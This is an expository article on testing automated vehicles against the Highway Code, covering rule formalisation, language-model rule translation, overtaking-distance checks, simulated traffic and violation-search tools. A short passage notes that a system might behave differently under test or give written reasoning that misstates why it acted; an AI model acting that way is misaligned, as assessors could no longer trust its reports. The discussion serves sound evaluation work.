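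Operating limits can also serve as conditions for when a check applies, since motorway checks are of no use for a vehicle that drives only in towns. But the assessor needs a separate, always active check that the vehicle is within its limits. Otherwise a vehicle could avoid every other check by driving outside them.

A check that never applies creates the opposite problem. In logic, "if the vehicle overtakes, it keeps its distance" is true of a vehicle that never overtakes, so a thousand drives without overtaking would give a thousand passes. Dagda and colleagues avoid this by scoring each rule +1 if the vehicle satisfies it, −1 if the vehicle violates it and 0 if it does not apply. An overall pass rate can still hide failures on individual rules. Before training with the checks, their model had an overall pass rate of 92.9%, but it failed the check on giving way to pedestrians and other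 road users every time that check applied.

### Labelling law and advice

None of this separates breaking the law from ignoring advice. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes a program that does, called RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor). The vehicle's software sends RoTRA its beliefs about the road, its intentions, and whether the situation is normal or an emergency. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions all appear in that message and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should".

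Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out those that make no sense for an automated vehicle, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and wrote the rest as 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. The total grew because they had to split some rules. Under Rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, may also use fog lights, and must switch the fog lights off when visibility improves. In RoTRA this becomes one rule for poor visibility ("must" headlights on, "should" fog lights on) and another for clear visibility ("must" fog lights off).

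This translation mistakenly changes a "may" to a "should". The Code permits fog lights in poor visibility but does not recommend them, so an assessor who relied on RoTRA would wrongly record a vehicle with its fog lights off as ignoring the Code's advice.

Labels let an assessor report that a vehicle followed every legal requirement in a drive but only some of the advice, and list the advice it ignored. Collenette and colleagues tested this with simple simulated cars on a grid. One car followed everything that RoTRA returned. Another, called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" actions and otherwise finished as fast as it could. Both stopped at red lights. The morally bankrupt car overtook safely but then stayed in the overtaking lane, and it made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic.

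They would fail that car in a driving test, although they consider its driving technically legal. That is doubtful, because they accept that the right turn violated two of the "must" actions that RoTRA returns: driving with care and attention, and driving with consideration for others. The car presumably did nothing about these duties because nobody had defined them in a form a program could follow. A report that uses the labels therefore needs a further entry for ignored advice that may amount to careless driving, and a person will have to fill it in.

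Dagda and colleagues' priority check covers both people on a crossing when the vehicle has a red light, where the law applies, and people waiting to cross a side road, where the Code only gives advice. Because the check does not label these rules as law or advice, a failure does not show which kind the vehicle broke.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

RoTRA's rules describe a single moment, but much driving advice is about what should happen before or after something else. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a version with the symbols G for "always", F for "eventually", U for "until" and H for "at every moment of a past period". In these symbols, the five-second check on signalling at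 a motorway exit is:

G ( enters exit lane → H[0,5] indicator on )

In words, whenever the vehicle is entering the exit lane, its indicator has been on for the previous five seconds. The rule for a red light, "stopped U green", means that the vehicle remains stopped until the light turns green.

Signal temporal logic, the version that Zeng and colleagues use, can also measure how badly a vehicle fails. Take the condition that the time gap to the vehicle ahead is always more than two seconds. The score at each moment is the gap minus two, and the score for the drive is the lowest of these. A vehicle whose smallest gap is 1.9 seconds scores −0.1 and one whose smallest gap is half a second scores −1.5, whereas a pass-or-fail check would fail both without distinguishing them. Zeng and colleagues also divide each score by a typical value of the quantity, so that scores in seconds can be compared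 with scores in metres. The score for the drive doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a vehicle whose gap drops to 1.9 seconds for a moment scores the same as one whose gap stays there for an hour.

Harper and colleagues wrote their assertions in SQL, a standard database language that can also compare one moment with another, and combined it with ready-made functions for measuring shapes on a map. Temporal logic is more compact, and search tools such as LawBreaker use formal versions of traffic laws to look for drives that break them. But few lawyers can read SQL or temporal logic, which weakens the review by hand. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog and back, so a lawyer could review the rules without reading code.

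### Using language models to translate the rules

Translating hundreds of rules by hand is slow, and the work has to be repeated for each country and updated for each new edition of the rules, so researchers have tried using large language models. An early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

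Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how often such translations are right. They took twenty rules about the solid white line from German court decisions and had GPT-4.1 translate each into Prolog in three ways. The model got 12 right when given the rules in ordinary English with 19 worked examples, and 11 when the rules had first been rewritten in a restricted English. It did best, with 15 right, when given no examples but instructed to identify who may do what and when, describe the scene, write the logic and explain it.

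A lead of three rules out of twenty is small, and every rule in the test was about the same road marking. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4.1. Still, if a quarter of the translations were wrong in a set as large as RoTRA's, almost 80 rules would be faulty.

One method wrote "and" for "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic "travelling straight ahead or turning left". All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The best method also mistranslated the only rule of the twenty that contains a figure, a ban on stopping less than 3 metres from the line. The model had trouble with time as well, and tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban. It did not put numbers on vague terms, so a "safe distance" became a condition called "safe_distance". That is probably better than an invented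 figure, but the assessor still has to supply one.

Some newer systems check the model's output automatically. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one language model writes the program and another judges whether it matches the regulation, repeating until both the judge and the compiler accept it. Zeng and colleagues use a language model to draft descriptions of test scenarios in temporal logic, and a type checker returns any errors for repair. Compilers and type checkers catch logic that breaks the rules of the language, but they miss valid logic that has an "and" where it should have an "or". A person still needs to do the final review because a second language model might misread the rule in the same way as the first and miss the error too.

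A correct rule can also be checked in the wrong situations. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify where each of 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law applies, using a list of 227 tags for things such as junction types and weather. A small model with no extra training found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. If its tags were used to trigger checks, about four in five would trigger one in the wrong place. For example, the model tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and crossings, even when the provision wasn't about them.

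Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled examples, had the opposite problem. Of the tags the model then chose, 87% were correct, but it found only 39% of the correct tags, so many checks would never run. Jian and colleagues propose training a short prompt for each tag. This method found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of its choices were correct. This is much better, but about a quarter of the triggers would still be wrong.

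Searching the Highway Code for the word "MUST" would separate most of the law from the advice. American rules are more scattered. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from Boston's traffic regulations, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, court cases and a list of driving norms. The model sorted the relevant passages into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, then judged whether each possible action was compliant and whether it was safe. For instance, it judged accelerating over an empty pedestrian crossing to be compliant but not safe.

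The model correctly judged all 76 actions in 30 written scenarios, compared with 82% without the passages, and it was right about 32 of 35 real street scenes. These figures measure only the final judgements, so they don't show how often the model sorted a passage wrongly. One of the written scenarios suggests that the sorting needs its own test. Its passage from the driver's manual was a caution to make sure the other driver is yielding, even if you have the right of way. The expected answer was that driving on at a steady speed was non-compliant as well as unsafe, which appears to turn advice into law.

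### Advice that cannot be checked from outside

Some clauses of Rule 163 concern what goes on in the driver's mind. Drivers should "not assume that you can simply follow a vehicle ahead which is overtaking", should glance into the blind spot if necessary, and should "take extra care at night". Harper and colleagues did not write assertions for clauses about a driver's decisions, which an outside observer cannot see. These omissions matter more for safety than for the legal half of the British test. Regulators must assume that nobody can prove the imaginary driver's state of mind, but a vehicle that never checks its blind spot may have avoided crashes so far only by luck.

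An assessor can often test for the consequences instead. To find out whether the vehicle checks its blind spot, the assessor can place a simulated motorcyclist there just before the vehicle needs to pull out. To find out whether it follows an overtaking car without checking for room, the assessor can run the same overtake with room for two vehicles and then with room for only one. If the vehicle pulls out in both cases, it is not checking for room. Failures are more informative than passes, because a vehicle may stay in its lane for an unrelated reason.

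An assessor can test for "extra care" without a fixed threshold by running the same scenario by day and by night and checking whether the vehicle slows down or leaves more room in the dark. The reason given in Rule 163 is that speed and distance are harder to judge at night. A vehicle that measures distance by laser may not have this difficulty, so driving the same way at night would not necessarily be a fault.

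When a check depends on the vehicle's plans, Harper and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case. A gentle overtake needs more clear road than a brisk one, so an assessor who cannot see the plan can require enough road for a gentle overtake. This causes false alarms, and in their own simulation it made a safe overtake fail the check.

The alternative is to give the assessor access to the vehicle's beliefs and plans, which RoTRA needs anyway. Collenette and colleagues point out that this would show whether a vehicle broke a rule because it misread the road or because it ignored the rule. But they have to assume that the vehicle's reports are truthful, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. A simulator offers some protection because the assessor can compare the vehicle's reports with what is actually on the simulated road.

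Plans are harder to verify than beliefs, and a written explanation is weak evidence of either. The driving model that Dagda and colleagues trained has one output for steering and throttle commands and another for written reasoning. The written reasoning could give a pedestrian as the reason for slowing when the actual cause was something else, and an assessor who read only the explanation would not find out.

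## Worked example of a check on overtaking distance

Rule 162 in the Highway Code's *Using the road* says that before overtaking, drivers should make sure that "the road is sufficiently clear ahead", that nobody is beginning to overtake them, and that there is a suitable gap in front of the road user they plan to pass. The first condition is hard to turn into an assertion because the amount of clear road needed depends on how the driver is going to overtake. Harper and colleagues therefore built a physical model of an overtake, used it to calculate how much clear road the vehicle would need, and compared that with the clear road it had.

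A simpler reading is that the road is clear if the vehicle has room to stop. Irvine (2023), discussing how to write road rules for automated driving systems, asks whether "road is clear ahead" means the same as stopping distance. Stopping distance is a useful starting point, but it is too short on its own.

### Stopping distance as a formula

The Code gives typical stopping distances for only six speeds, from 20 to 70 mph, so Harper and colleagues fitted a formula to them. With v as the speed in mph and the result in metres, it is:

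stopping distance = 0.300v + 0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²

The first two terms are the thinking distance, which the vehicle covers before the driver starts to brake, and the last two are the braking distance. At 25 mph the thinking distance is 7.6 metres and the braking distance is 9.1 metres, for a total of 16.7 metres. At 70 mph the formula gives 93.8 metres. The Code's figure, which Oxfordshire County Council's *Cut your speed* reproduces, is 96 metres (21 thinking and 75 braking).

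An error of two metres hardly matters at 70 mph, but the formula gives a shorter distance than the table at all six speeds, so the error always favours the vehicle. The likely cause is rounding. Using 0.0154 as the final coefficient, which rounds to 0.015, would bring the result at 70 mph to within half a metre of the table. An assessor could avoid the problem by working in feet, because in the Code's figures the thinking distance in feet equals the speed in mph, and the braking distance in feet is the speed squared divided by 20. At 70 mph that gives 70 + 245 = 315 feet, which matches the table.

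The table itself is open to more serious criticism. It assumes a thinking time of 0.67 seconds. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, from the road safety charity Brake, reports that a Transport Research Laboratory review commissioned by the charity found an average of 1.5 seconds, which adds 25 metres to the stopping distance at 70 mph. The braking distances, however, look long for a modern car. According to the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), the table's stopping distances have not changed since the 1960s.

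These two errors partly cancel. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 40 metres before braking. If the car then stops in 132 feet, the American average that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use, it covers another 40. The total is 80 metres, compared with 73 in the Code. For an automated vehicle, an assessor would have to measure the reaction time instead of using a human one. But the driver coming the other way will usually be human, so the human figure still matters.

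### How much road an overtake needs

Harper and colleagues use stopping distance to define a vehicle's *danger space*, the stretch of road ahead that it would need in order to stop. The vehicle may hit anything inside that space even if the driver reacts normally. Rule 126 of the Highway Code similarly advises drivers never to get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance. When two vehicles approach each other in the same lane, they may be unable to stop in time once their danger spaces overlap.

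An overtaking vehicle also has to get past and return to its own lane. Harper and colleagues call the clear road it needs for this the *safe distance ahead*, and build it up from three stages:

1. **Pulling out.** The vehicle moves from its own lane into the opposite one.
2. **Passing.** It draws level with the other road user and gets clear of them.
3. **Cutting in.** It moves back into its own lane.

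The vehicle uses up road in each stage, and an oncoming vehicle uses up more from the other end. If both keep a constant speed, a simplified version of the calculation, with no safety margin, is:

distance needed = length of the three stages × (1 + oncoming speed ÷ overtaking speed)

When the two speeds are equal, the distance needed is twice the length of the manoeuvre. A vehicle that takes 20 metres to get round a parked car and back into its lane needs 40 metres of clear road.

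Passing something moving takes much longer. Suppose the vehicle from the wet afternoon, at 28 mph, pulls out 10 metres behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h and returns 10 metres in front. Including the lengths of the car and the bicycle, it has to gain about 26 metres on the cyclist. That takes 3.5 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 43 metres. If an oncoming car is also doing 28 mph, the overtake needs 87 metres of clear road. With gaps of 20 metres instead of 10, it needs about 153. If the oncoming car is 120 metres away, the road is therefore sufficiently clear for an overtake with 10-metre gaps but not for one with 20-metre gaps.

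### Three runs and nine verdicts

Harper and colleagues tested the model in a simulator. The automated vehicle pulled out to pass a stationary vehicle while another came towards it, with both moving vehicles travelling at 25 mph. They ran this three times, with the oncoming vehicle 76.43, 58.33 and 35.63 metres away. They judged each run three times, assuming a relaxed, nominal or aggressive driving style for the automated vehicle. A relaxed driver uses more road to complete the manoeuvre, so the safe distance ahead is longer.

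The aggressive style needs 40.02 metres. The verdicts imply that the nominal style needs between 58.33 and 76.43 metres and the relaxed style needs at least 76.43 metres.

| Distance to the oncoming vehicle | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.43 m (safe overtake) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58.33 m (near miss) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

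The near miss is the most troubling result, because it passes if the assessor assumes an aggressive style. The recording is the same in all three columns, so the verdict depends entirely on which driving style the assessor assumes. Even under the aggressive style, the run had only 18 metres more than it needed, a distance that two vehicles with a closing speed of 50 mph cover in 0.8 seconds.

Stopping distance alone would have been a worse test, because a vehicle that keeps going needs more room than one that stops. By the fitted formula, two vehicles at 25 mph need 33.3 metres between them to stop. All three runs had more than that, so an assessor who took "sufficiently clear" to mean room for both vehicles to stop would have passed every one. Using the laboratory's thinking time of 1.5 seconds would raise the figure to about 52 metres, which would fail the shortest run but still pass the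 near miss.

If the check assumes the worst case, which here is the relaxed style, it fails even the safe overtake. The tester could instead have the system overtake repeatedly on an empty simulated road and use the longest distance it takes as its requirement. But the system may overtake faster when it detects oncoming traffic, so this would also produce some false alarms. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) avoids assuming a style by grading each run from aggressive to conservative on measured behaviour, such as how close the vehicle came to a collision and how hard it braked.

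An assessor also has good reason not to accept the aggressive style as an excuse, even for a system that really does drive that way. Rule 163 advises drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, but not to cut in. A developer who argues that its vehicle needed only 40 metres because it returns to its lane so sharply may be defending it under Rule 162 by admitting a fault under Rule 163. A careful and competent driver would presumably not plan to overtake like that. The assessor should therefore distinguish between using an assumed style to predict what the vehicle will do and using it to set the standard for what the vehicle ought to do.

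Three runs are very little evidence. The runs took place on a straight road, and Harper and colleagues scripted them, so no real driving system decided when to pull out. The experiment therefore shows that the check works as a calculation, but not how often an actual automated vehicle would fail it. The relaxed column also contains only failures. A faulty check that failed every overtake would have produced the same column, so a fourth run with the oncoming vehicle much further away would have been worth adding.

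The check also relies on the road being straight, so that no oncoming traffic is hidden from view. A simulator records the position of every vehicle, including one around a bend that the vehicle under test cannot detect. If the check used only the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle, a system that overtook on a blind bend would pass whenever the road beyond happened to be empty. Under Rule 166, drivers should not overtake where they cannot see far enough ahead to be sure it is safe. On a winding road, the assessor should therefore also measure how far the vehicle could see, and assume that an oncoming vehicle might be just beyond that point.

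### Checking throughout the overtake

Each simulated run was judged once, on whether the vehicle had enough road when it pulled out. Harper and colleagues also applied four checks throughout a video of a real overtake. About six seconds in, the overtaking vehicle began to fail checks it had been passing. Their results table shows three of the four failing, although one sentence in the paper refers to all four failing. An assessor who had applied the checks only at the start, as an execution condition, would have recorded a good overtake.

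Two vehicles approaching each other at 50 mph each come 268 metres closer in six seconds. In that time, an oncoming vehicle can appear from a side road or speed up, and the driver being overtaken can accelerate, which lengthens the passing stage. The overtaking vehicle can also travel more slowly than its plan required. A single measurement at the moment of pulling out does not capture any of these changes.

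Each time the assessor repeats the check, they have to recalculate the required distance from the vehicle's current position, because the vehicle needs less clear road as it completes each stage. Suppose that the whole manoeuvre in the 76.43-metre run is 30 metres long, so that the vehicle needs 60 metres of clear road at the start. Once it and the oncoming vehicle have each covered 20 metres, the distance between them is down to 36 metres. A check that still required 60 metres would fail the vehicle, even though only 10 metres of the manoeuvre remain and it now needs just 20 metres of clear road. Without the recalculation, nearly every overtake with oncoming traffic would seem to go wrong partway through.

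A failure partway through also means something different from a failure at the start, because Rule 162 is about what drivers should make sure of before overtaking. If the road was clear enough when the vehicle pulled out, and another driver then did something nobody could have expected, the vehicle has not gone against that advice, and its response is what matters. A vehicle that has not yet drawn level can usually brake and drop back behind the road user it was overtaking, while one that is nearly past may be safer finishing. A useful report would give the time of the first failure, the vehicle's position at that moment and what it did next.

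The video study covers only one overtake, and positions taken from video are less exact than those from a simulator, which matters when a vehicle passes or fails a check by a few metres. Still, it is the only part of this work that uses a real road, and it suggests that assessors could apply the same checks to recordings from vehicles already in service.

### Caution and progress

Harper and colleagues treat the choice of driving style as a trade-off between safety and progress. A longer required distance prevents more dangerous overtakes, but it also rules out more safe ones, and the vehicle spends longer stuck behind whatever is in front. At 25 mph, the requirements for the three styles divide the possible distances into four zones:

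| Clear road available | Styles that pass | Consequence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 40.02 m | None | Pulling out is a fault on any assumption |
| From 40.02 m to the nominal requirement | Aggressive only | A pass here can include a near miss |
| From the nominal to the relaxed requirement | Nominal and aggressive | A fail here can include a safe overtake |
| Above the relaxed requirement | All three | The distance gives no reason to object |

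The verdict is easy to reach in the first and last zones, but in the middle two, where two of the three simulated runs fell, it depends on the assumed style.

How much a vehicle gains by driving aggressively depends on how busy the road is. Suppose that 600 oncoming vehicles an hour arrive at random, travelling at 25 mph (invented figures). They are then 67 metres apart on average, and the chance that the next one is at least a given distance away is e^(−distance ÷ 67). The next vehicle is far enough away to meet the aggressive requirement of 40.02 metres about 55% of the time. It is far enough away to meet the relaxed requirement, which is at least 76.43 metres, no more than 32% of the time. With only 100 oncoming vehicles an hour, the figures are 91% and at most 83%, so driving aggressively gains much less.

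On these figures, a strict requirement causes little delay on a quiet road, but on a busy one the vehicle mostly has to wait. Waiting seems reasonable when the alternative is a near miss, since nothing in Rule 162 obliges anyone to overtake. But a vehicle that never overtakes would pass this check every time, and it could hold up traffic for miles behind a slow tractor. An assessor can look for this by counting how often the vehicle stayed where it was despite having more distance than the relaxed requirement and a suitable gap to return to. A few such cases mean little, because the vehicle may have been about to turn off. If it happens on most journeys, the system is probably too cautious, and the assessor should report that alongside its passes.

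## Building the scenarios and traffic for a virtual test

Harper and colleagues scripted three overtakes by hand, enough to try out a check but far too few to judge a driving system. A full virtual test needs hundreds or thousands of drives. The assessor has to decide which situations to include, what values to give them and how the other road users behave, then look for situations nobody thought to list.

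A team at the University of Michigan made most of these decisions in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which proposes a black-box test in two parts. The *Driver Licensing Test* puts the vehicle through a fixed list of short situations. The *Driving Intelligence Test* sends it on whole trips through simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. The team tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that may not perform as well as commercial ones. They gave it the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the results cover its driving decisions but not its perception.

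### Which situations to include

The team started from the operating limits, which were American city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. They then took 14 situations from an existing library, including a car cutting in, an oncoming car drifting out of its lane, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and a car joining a roundabout. They calculate that these represent 71.5% of the crashes within those limits, and they do not regard the list as complete.

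Most of these situations are ordinary. The team justifies this by citing a study which found that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Crash records are a poor guide to which advice to test, though. Close passes rarely end in contact, so a scenario list drawn from crashes can easily leave out overtaking a cyclist, as this one does. It includes a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk but not one waiting beside it, and no scenario includes rain, so the advice for wet roads is never tested. A British assessor could instead list every Highway Code clause that applies within the vehicle's operating limits and make sure at least one scenario triggers the check for each.

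### Setting the values for a cut-in

In the cut-in scenario, a car from the next lane moves in front of the vehicle under test. The tester cannot control the speed of a black-box vehicle, so the Michigan team described each case by the distance and the difference in speed between the two vehicles at the start. The other car changes lanes along a fixed curve at constant speed.

To find realistic values, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic. They then worked out, for each combination of distance and speed, the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. Ignoring reaction time, a simple version of that calculation is:

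braking needed = (difference in speed)² ÷ (2 × distance)

If the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph and a car pulls in 5 metres ahead at 20 mph, the difference in speed is 4.5 metres per second and the vehicle must brake at about 2 m/s². Halving the distance doubles the braking needed, and doubling the difference in speed quadruples it.

The team compared the braking needed with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins, and sorted the cases into five risk levels.

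| Risk level | Braking needed, compared with the recorded drivers | Included in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Mid | In the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | In the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than any driver braked | No |

They divided the three middle levels into a grid, with smaller cells where the risk was higher, and took one case from the centre of each cell. They ran each of the resulting 46 cases three times because the behaviour of the driving system and the simulator can both vary between runs.

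Comparing the cases with human braking is a sensible way to choose them, because it leaves out collisions that no driver could prevent and cut-ins that need no response. But some of these cut-ins are the best cases for testing whether a vehicle follows advice. Suppose a car pulls in 10 metres ahead at exactly the vehicle's own speed of 30 mph. No braking is needed, so the test omits the case as trivial. However, the gap is now only three-quarters of a second, and Rule 168 of the Highway Code advises drivers to drop back to a two-second gap when someone overtakes and pulls in ahead. To test whether the vehicle follows that advice, an assessor should put the trivial cases back in and check whether the gap returns to two seconds within a set time.

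### What Autoware passed and failed

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios, meaning it got through every case in them without a collision in any of the three runs. Overall, it failed 224 of 723 cases, or 31%. The paper's introduction gives the number of scenarios passed as eight, but its abstract, results section and table all support six.

| Scenario | Cases | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 40 | 0 |
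| Pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Car cutting in | 46 | 14 |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 51 |

Some of the failures were in easy cases. In one that the Michigan team classed as low risk, a pedestrian began 14.7 metres away, but Autoware braked late, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 in two of the scenarios on a test track. It passed all ten cases they sampled.

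In this test, a case fails only if there is a collision, so a vehicle could ignore all advice on distance and still get a perfect score. This makes the test weak for present purposes. Autoware passed all 40 cases of merging into a roundabout, although on average it came within 2.05 metres of the other vehicle. In the 40 car-following cases, its smallest gap averaged 5.5 metres. That is less than one second at any speed above about 12 mph, but the published table does not include the speed, so it is unclear whether Autoware was tailgating or pulling up behind a stationary car.

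The team accepts that testers should also check compliance with traffic law, and that only their traffic-light scenario does so. This would be easy to fix, because an assessor could apply assertions about distance and signalling to the same drives.

### How other road users behave

The other road users in the Driver Licensing Test follow a script, so the car that cuts in holds its speed whatever the vehicle under test does. Scripted cases are easy to repeat, but they test only how the vehicle copes with trouble that the tester has arranged, not whether it gets itself into trouble, for example by lingering in another driver's blind spot.

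For the Driving Intelligence Test, the Michigan team therefore simulated continuous traffic on a model of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers follow one another and change lanes according to two standard models, both of which assume traffic without crashes. The team therefore gave every driver a small chance, at each moment, of failing to notice a vehicle, sign or traffic light for a while, and adjusted these chances using five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, but this is weak evidence of realism because the team had used the same records to adjust the simulation.

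At that rate, a vehicle that drove as well as a human would crash about once in every 330,000 miles. Measuring such a rate directly would take an enormous amount of simulation. The team used *importance sampling* instead, which means making dangerous events much more common than they really are and then counting each resulting crash for less. The formula is:

crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over n runs, of (crash × weight)

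weight = probability of the run in natural traffic ÷ probability of the run in the altered traffic

Here "crash" is 1 if the vehicle crashed in that run and 0 if it did not.

In an invented example, another driver runs a red light on 1 in 10,000 of the vehicle's visits to a junction. The vehicle hits that driver 30% of the time and never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.3, or 0.00003 per visit. In 1,000 natural visits, there is a 90% chance that nobody runs the light, so the assessor would probably learn nothing.

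Now suppose the assessor raises the chance of a red-light runner to 1 in 10. The same 1,000 visits then include about 100 red-light runners and about 30 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated rate is 30 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00003, which is correct. In natural traffic, it would have taken a million visits to produce 30 crashes.

The Michigan team multiplied the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. In the example, 3,000 × 0.0001 is 0.3, which the limit would reduce to 0.1. A real run has many moments, and its weight is the product of the ratios at all of them. At each critical moment, the software changes the behaviour of only one road user. It multiplies the probability of each possible move by the probability that the move will cause a crash, then picks the road user whose moves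 score highest.

To estimate the second of these, the software uses a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. The weights can correct for a poor model as long as the altered traffic can still produce every situation in which the vehicle might crash. But the time saved depends on the vehicle and the model having trouble in the same situations. If the vehicle has a fault that human drivers don't have, the situations that trigger it may stay as rare as before.

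After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the team estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or about once every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a car that was edging in and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware stopped in a junction on a green light because its predictions did not account for the red light facing another driver.

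Autoware also crashed several times when it had priority because it did not slow for drivers who were clearly not going to give way. Such driving follows the rules of priority but is still bad. The Highway Code advises drivers to "always give way if it can help to avoid an incident".

The crash estimate excludes runs in which Autoware got stuck. This is reasonable for measuring crashes, but a vehicle that blocks a roundabout inconveniences other people, so an assessor of good driving should count those runs separately.

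An assessor could use the same simulated traffic to measure how often a vehicle ignores advice. This would usually not require importance sampling, because vehicles ignore advice much more often than they crash. If a vehicle passed one cyclist in twenty too closely, 1,000 ordinary simulated passes would include about 50 examples. The traffic would need to include cyclists to overtake and pedestrians waiting at the kerb, whereas the two Michigan traffic models cover car-following and lane changes.

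### Searching for breaches

Simulated traffic produces unlisted situations by chance, but testers can also search for them by using the result of each drive to design the next. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, used this kind of search to find violations of traffic law, whereas earlier tools had mostly searched for collisions.

LawBreaker starts with a law written in temporal logic and lists the different ways to break it. Under Chinese law, for instance, a vehicle that has crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. In LawBreaker's version of this rule, a vehicle can fail by hesitating at the line or by rushing through when it had room to stop. The program then runs 20 random scenarios and scores each one using signal temporal logic, with higher scores for drives that came closer to a breach. It favours the highest-scoring scenarios, mixes their features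 and randomly changes details such as positions, speeds and weather. After 20 rounds, it has run 420 drives.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They found breaches of 14 Chinese traffic laws, and 173 of the drives also caused accidents (77 with the older version and 96 with the newer one). Some breaches, such as those of the turn-signal rules, caused no accidents, so a search for collisions would have missed them. The Highway Code only advises drivers to signal before a turn, but the search works the same way whether or not a rule is legally binding.

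The search was only slightly better than chance. Averaged over the six combinations of scenario and software version, it found about 23 of 82 possible kinds of breach, while the same number of random drives found 20. Writing the laws as checks probably contributed more than the method of choosing drives. The 173 accidents do not give an accident rate, because the program was designed to find problems and did not weight the results to correct for this.

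Newer tools find more breaches. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on 12,800 LawBreaker scenarios to compose situations in which several vehicles interact. The network's scenarios led Apollo 8.0 to break all 81 of the Chinese rules tested. At two-way junctions, they averaged 6.41 breaches each, 56% more than LawBreaker's scenarios but only 8% more than those of ABLE, a tool that came between the two.

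ROMAN also directs the search towards the breaches that matter most. A language model gives each one a score from 0 to 4 for severity and another for how often it occurs, and the weight is:

weight = severity × occurrence ÷ 4

A rare but deadly breach, with scores of 4 for severity and 1 for frequency, gets a weight of 1, while a common, moderately dangerous one, with scores of 2 and 4, gets a weight of 2. This weighting could suit close passes of cyclists, which are common and only occasionally disastrous. But Chi and colleagues use official penalties as a baseline for severity, and breaking an advisory rule carries no penalty of its own. An assessor would need to score its severity from something else, such as injury data.

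*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, a tool that uses a language model to turn each law into a region of road that the vehicle must not enter in certain conditions. SLaFE then positions other vehicles to block the legal routes and leave the illegal one open. When a scenario comes close to breaking one law, SLaFE reuses it for similar laws. In a test on ten Chinese and American laws, it made Apollo 7.0 break all ten, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. The next best tool, VioHawk, caused violations of nine laws, and LawBreaker caused violations of two. Without reusing scenarios across laws, SLaFE caused violations of nine and took 8.6 minutes on average.

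SLaFE's method would adapt well to advice about distance. The region to avoid would be the strip within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, and the program would use parked cars and oncoming traffic to try to force the vehicle into it. The test would be fair because Rule 163 advises waiting behind the cyclist when there is not enough room, so the vehicle can nearly always comply.

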